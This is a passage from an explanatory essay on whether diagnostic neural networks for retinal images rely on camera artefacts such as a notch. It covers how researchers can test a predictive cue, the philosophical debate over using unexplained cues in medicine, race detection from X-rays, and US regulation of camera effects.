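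Another paired study, *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation* (2025), recruited patients aged 50 and over at an eye hospital in southern India. It used a second network to give Optain and Topcon photographs a common style. The diagnostic network performed best on Optain photographs when it was trained on a mixture of original and adapted images and tested on adapted ones, with an accuracy of 79.2% and a kappa of 0.893. Adapting the style also reduced false positives on Optain photographs. This suggests that something in the camera's style had caused some of the diagnostic network's errors, but colour, contrast or sharpness could be responsible, and the study did not test a notch separately.

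Editing the notch in paired photographs would separate its effect from that of the rest of the camera's style. The scores below are invented averages for the same healthy eyes.

| | With notch | Without notch |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A, which leaves a notch | 0.60 (original) | 0.45 (erased) |
| Camera B, which does not | 0.50 (pasted) | 0.35 (original) |

The notch adds 0.15 to the score on either camera, and everything else about camera A adds 0.10. If the network were instead using the notch to correct for camera A's colours, the two original photographs would have similar scores and the edited photographs would have wrong ones.

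Tang's comparison of Canon and Nikon photographs is less informative about the notch because the two cameras were used on different patients. Her classifiers detected retinopathy with almost the same AUC on both, but graded its severity less accurately on the Nikon photographs.

The stable AUC does not show that a retinopathy model would ignore a notch, because Tang trained the classifiers on photographs from one camera. A mark that appears on every photograph cannot help separate diseased eyes from healthy ones, so the classifiers could not have learned the shortcut suspected in the 2019 paper, which requires photographs from more than one camera.

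The fall in grading does not show that a notch was the cause either. Specialists rated the field of view as inadequate in 15.8% of the Nikon photographs and 4.8% of the Canon ones, and a badly framed photograph can leave out the lesions that decide the grade. Focus was no worse on the Nikon. Tang acknowledges that her data cannot fully separate the effect of the camera from that of picture quality. The fall also depended on the classifier, since one type graded Nikon photographs better than Canon ones at all four image resolutions she tried.

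### From a predictive feature to a sign of disease

If a patch of retina passes these tests, researchers still have to work out which feature in it matters, such as the width of a vessel, and measure it directly. They can then test, without the network, whether the measurement predicts an outcome that doesn't depend on reading the photograph, such as later loss of sight.

Adjusting for other factors, such as age, is essential. Suppose 26% of patients with a wide vessel lose their sight within ten years, compared with 14% of other patients. Among older patients, 30% lose their sight whether or not the vessel is wide, and among younger patients, 10% do. The whole difference arises because 80% of the patients with wide vessels are older, compared with 20% of the rest. The wide vessel would then be a sign of age, which doctors already know.

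The notch would fail at this stage. If one camera leaves a notch on every photograph and no other camera does, researchers comparing photographs from the same camera have no notched and unnotched ones to compare. No statistical method can separate the notch's effect from the camera's in such data. A camera that leaves notches on only some of its pictures would allow the comparison.

Researchers can adjust only for what someone recorded. If wide vessels are associated with high blood pressure and the clinic never measured blood pressure, the link between wide vessels and loss of sight would remain after adjustment for camera, clinic and age, yet not be specific to retinopathy. Adjustment also cannot supply data on missing patients, such as those whom the screening programme in Lang's study may have referred elsewhere. Researchers can also adjust for too much. If the vessel change damages sight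 by causing haemorrhages, comparing only patients with the same number of haemorrhages would hide a real effect.

A feature that passes all these tests may still not be the one the network uses. DeGrave describes a study that defined visual features of fundus photographs by hand and used them to predict the patient's sex. These features accounted for only part of the accuracy that neural networks achieve. The rest might come from features that people could learn to recognise, or from patterns too faint for anyone to see. To show that the network uses a measured feature, the researchers would have to change that feature in the photographs and find that the network's score changes with it.

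New patients provide the hardest test, especially if they come from a place where the suspected confounder works differently. In the invented data, a clinic that used cameras A and B the other way round would reduce the notch's AUC from 0.71 to 0.29, while a real sign's AUC should stay above 0.5. The Italian pathologists who looked for tumour beside fat changed even more by replacing the scanner and the network with a microscope.

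A failure in new patients is harder to interpret than a success, because the sign may be real but too faint for the new camera to capture. Rom and colleagues gave roughly this explanation for their network's poor results on two cameras. Measuring the feature by hand in sharp photographs from the new clinic would help to settle the question. If the feature is still associated with the outcome, the network failed because of the camera. If not, the original finding probably depended on how the first clinic collected its data.

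## Should a predictive cue be used before anyone can explain it?

Suppose a patch of retina predicts loss of sight in new patients, on other cameras and after adjustment for age, but nobody knows what in the patch matters or how it relates to the disease. If software that uses the patch finds 920 of every 1,000 diseased eyes, and software limited to known signs finds 880, ignoring the patch means missing 40 more. But without an explanation for why the patch works, nobody knows what might make it stop working.

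### Is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can use a predictive cue before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

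In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a comparison of ways to deal with opaque models in medicine, Grote (2023) summarises London's proposal that hospitals should judge diagnostic models as they judge other treatments, preferably by randomised trials. On this view, a model that passes does not also need an explanation.

Grote objects that trial results for a model carry over to new settings less well than trial results for a drug. Philosophers dispute how far drug results apply in ordinary practice, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, patients or labelling differ. At a hospital in Thailand, a retinopathy model could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting, although it had outperformed ophthalmologists during development.

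A trial at clinics where the notched camera serves sicker patients could correctly find the model accurate. That result would no longer apply once the clinics exchanged cameras, and staff who didn't know about the notch would have no reason to repeat the trial. London wants hospitals to use models only for tasks they have been validated for and to keep auditing them. Audits would eventually expose the failure, but an explanation could warn staff before they moved the camera.

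Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that preferring explainable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. The interpretable system could then help more patients, if doctors act on its alerts more often. For example, if the black box gives 920 correct alerts and doctors act on 80% of them, 736 patients benefit. If the interpretable system gives 880 and doctors act on 90%, 792 patients benefit.

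But doctors' willingness to follow a model doesn't show that they can tell when it is wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians using AI more accurate. In the hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, however, maps did not reliably protect clinicians from biased models. A trial can settle whether explanations help with a particular product by comparing doctors who use it with and without them, so the objection is compatible with London's main demand, which is for testing.

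### Evidence about the disease or about the network?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks what prevents people from understanding a disease through an opaque model. Her answer is mainly "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One predicts melanoma from photographs of the skin. Link uncertainty is low, because extensive research already connects the appearance of moles with cancer.
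- Deep Patient predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. Link uncertainty is higher. The network had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, which suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
- Another guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and photographic conventions. Link uncertainty is very high.

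Sullivan argues that opacity cannot explain why the three differ in how much they help us understand, since all three are equally opaque. When a network highlights an unexplained patch of retina, this suggests studying patients instead of trying to interpret the network's millions of parameters. The research on tumour cells beside fat supports her view, because pathologists confirmed the sign with a microscope without needing to know how the network computed its scores.

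The comparison shows that the link matters, but knowledge of the model matters too, because researchers can look for a link between a feature and the disease only once they know which feature the model uses. This applies even to the melanoma example. The appearance of moles is related to cancer, but the commercial detector that Winkler and colleagues tested also responded to surgical ink, and well-established knowledge about moles cannot justify a prediction based on ink.

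Sullivan accepts that we need a general idea of what a model uses, and thinks saliency maps largely provide it. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do. Editing images can often work better. Sullivan's argument still holds in a narrower form, in which researchers need to know which feature drives the score but not how the network detects it.

### Suggesting a sign and justifying its use

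Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists can use an opaque model to decide which hypothesis to pursue, then justify the hypothesis by other means. In Duede's view, opacity becomes a problem mainly when they treat the model's output itself as a finding or base a high-stakes decision on it.

One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to an algebraic property called its signature. A network predicted the signature from the geometry with about 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance, and a gradient-based method identified three geometric quantities as the most important. Mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved the new version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would stand even if the network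 had been right by accident.

In his other example, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. Researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not considered relevant explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three had been an input to the network.

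By this reasoning, a highlight that doctors reject is a good reason to start a study, even if the map that produced it is unreliable. Delavari and colleagues used maps this way to find differences between male and female retinas. But the method requires a hypothesis that people can state. The knot researchers began with named quantities, and the earthquake researchers had a list of known quantities to try. If a retinal pattern matches no known feature, the network may remain the only way to detect it, in which case researchers cannot test the pattern separately.

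The distinction also doesn't help a doctor who has to decide today whether to refer a patient. Duede says that opacity can cast doubt on a decision in medical diagnosis, and he doesn't think accuracy on held-out data usually meets a discipline's standard of justification. London would reply that a good clinical trial does meet medicine's standard.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate how well the software performs from what the cue means. A trial can justify the claim that this software, used in these clinics, finds more disease than doctors do without it. A hospital could reasonably act on that result while researchers are still investigating whether a particular change in the vessels is a sign of retinopathy, which the trial cannot establish.

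### Real patterns that people cannot see

A cue might stay unexplained because people cannot see or understand it. Buckner (2020) takes this possibility seriously in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered to make a network give the wrong answer, often so slightly that people see no difference. Networks trained only on such images classified ordinary photographs well, so the features people cannot see must contain useful information. Researchers had initially assumed that the networks were reacting to random quirks of their training data.

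Buckner argues that usefulness doesn't make a feature real in the sense that science needs. Between signal and noise there is a third category, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the light source, but there was no flare in the scene. Many birds, however, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Those contrasts are real and may matter in mating displays. A doctor who cannot see a retinal pattern doesn't know whether it is an artefact, like the flare, or a real feature, like the contrasts in plumage.

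Buckner proposes three ways to find out:

1. Researchers could classify the artefacts that networks produce and trace their causes, as they did for the checkerboard patterns that some image generators leave.
2. They could try different kinds of network on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to come from one network's design.
3. They could intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes.

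The second test would not expose the notch, because the notch comes from the camera and any network trained on the same photographs could learn it. Comparing results across different cameras would be a better test than comparing them across different networks.

The third test needs care in medicine because a sign is usually an effect of the disease. Cooling a feverish patient doesn't cure the infection, yet fever is a real sign of it. Researchers should instead check whether the sign changes when the disease is treated or gets worse. Buckner acknowledges that requiring a successful intervention may be too strict for some sciences.

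Whether something is an artefact also depends on the purpose, as Buckner acknowledges. A film director may add lens flares deliberately. The notch is an artefact to someone studying the retina but useful information to a technician sorting photographs by camera. A theory of artefacts could explain where a feature comes from, but we would still have to decide whether a diagnosis should depend on it.

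### Models designed to be understood

Grote says that when a map highlights something outside the usual diagnostic criteria, a clinician may struggle to tell whether it is an artefact or a meaningful pattern that humans have missed. He therefore favours models designed to be interpretable. The strict version of this approach uses simple models such as short decision trees, but he doubts these can match deep networks on images. He prefers hybrids, which combine a deep network with parts people can follow.

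Grote's main example is a network that Barnett and colleagues built for breast X-rays. It compares the edge of a suspicious mass with typical examples that it learned partly from radiologists' markings, and training penalises it for using other information. A doctor can see which example influenced the prediction. The network's AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have done on the same task, so the constraint's effect on accuracy is unknown.

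A model built this way would probably ignore the notch, but it might also ignore a real sign that the radiologists hadn't marked. Grote questions how well the approach would work where medical knowledge lags behind. He suggests using complex models for discovery and simpler ones in the clinic, so that a new sign could be added to the clinical model once researchers had identified it. Until then, patients would go without whatever benefit the sign offers.

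Grote is willing to give up some accuracy for stable performance, because a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy is lost and what care the patient would otherwise get. A patient who would otherwise see a specialist may lose little if an unexplained cue isn't used, but where there is no specialist, a well-tested opaque model may be much better than nothing.

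### The notch as information about the clinic

The notch has nothing to do with the eye, but it carries information about patients' risk if the notched camera serves a clinic with sicker patients. Doctors routinely use such information. The same faint dot should worry them more in a clinic where 40% of patients have retinopathy than in one where 10% do.

The difficulty is that the image score combines the clinic's risk with the evidence from the retina. It is safer to keep them separate and combine them openly:

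odds of disease = odds at this clinic × strength of the retinal evidence

For the dot in the earlier two-camera example, this gives a probability of 67% at the first clinic. A network that has learned the clinic's risk from the notch gives the same answer, so at first the two methods look equally good.

When the camera moves to the second clinic, staff using the open method replace the 40% prior with 10% and get the correct probability, 25%. The network still gives 67% when it detects a notch.

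A doctor who doesn't know how the network reaches its score can also count the same risk twice. Suppose the network gives a patient at the first clinic a 67% risk, and the doctor raises it because that clinic treats unusually sick patients. If the doctor compares the clinic's 40% risk with the 22% average across both clinics, the usual calculation multiplies the odds by about 2.4 and raises the estimate to 83%. This adjustment would be correct if the score reflected only the retina and the average risk, but the score already accounts for the clinic.

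To give the network a clinic's disease rate as an explicit input, someone has to measure the rate and keep it up to date, and a small clinic's rate may be uncertain. Developers also have to stop the network from inferring the rate from traces the camera leaves in the photographs, for example by rebalancing the training photographs, while keeping the traces it needs to correct for colour or brightness.

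### A real cue that a diagnosis should not rely on

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could identify patients' recorded race from X-rays, although radiologists cannot. Using this information in a diagnostic model could do harm, even though it is real and invisible to experts, the two properties that make an unexplained cue exciting.

Suppose 20% of patients in each of two racial groups have a disease, but one group has less access to specialists, so doctors diagnose only half of its cases. The records then show a rate of 10% in that group and 20% in the other. A network trained on these records could improve its measured accuracy by identifying race and lowering the underdiagnosed group's scores. Patients in that group would then get fewer referrals, so doctors would miss even more of their cases.

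Researchers could detect the problem by testing the network against an outcome that doesn't depend on access to a diagnosis, provided they followed both groups equally well. Testing it at another hospital would not reveal the problem if the same group had poor access there too. Comparing patients photographed with the same camera would not reveal it either.

Race would be a poor cue even if the recorded rates were correct. If one group has more disease because more of its members have gone without treatment, a network that uses race raises the score of everyone in that group, including those who have had good care. The clinic could ask each patient about previous treatment instead. Showing race openly as an input would make its effect easier to see, but would not correct the unfairness. Similarly, showing a clinic's disease rate as an input is enough only if using that rate is legitimate.

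Gichoya's finding means that developers cannot rule out that a diagnostic network uses race just because radiologists see no sign of race in the image. The finding doesn't show that every network does so, since a network can contain information that has no effect on its diagnoses. To rule out the use of race, developers would need something like the shortcut test that Brown and colleagues applied to age.

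### What the American rules require about cameras

The United States has a specific regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100, for software that screens retinal images for disease. It requires developers to describe how the camera's characteristics are expected to affect performance and to state minimum specifications. Their clinical data must also include an evaluation of how much performance varies with the user and the camera.

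These two requirements address the camera without requiring an explanation of which features the network uses, so they are close to London's position. How well they would detect reliance on a notch depends on the study's design. If developers tested each camera only at its usual clinic, a network that had learned the clinic's risk from the notch could look accurate on both cameras. Photographing the same patients with both cameras would show that the network's scores for them changed with the equipment.
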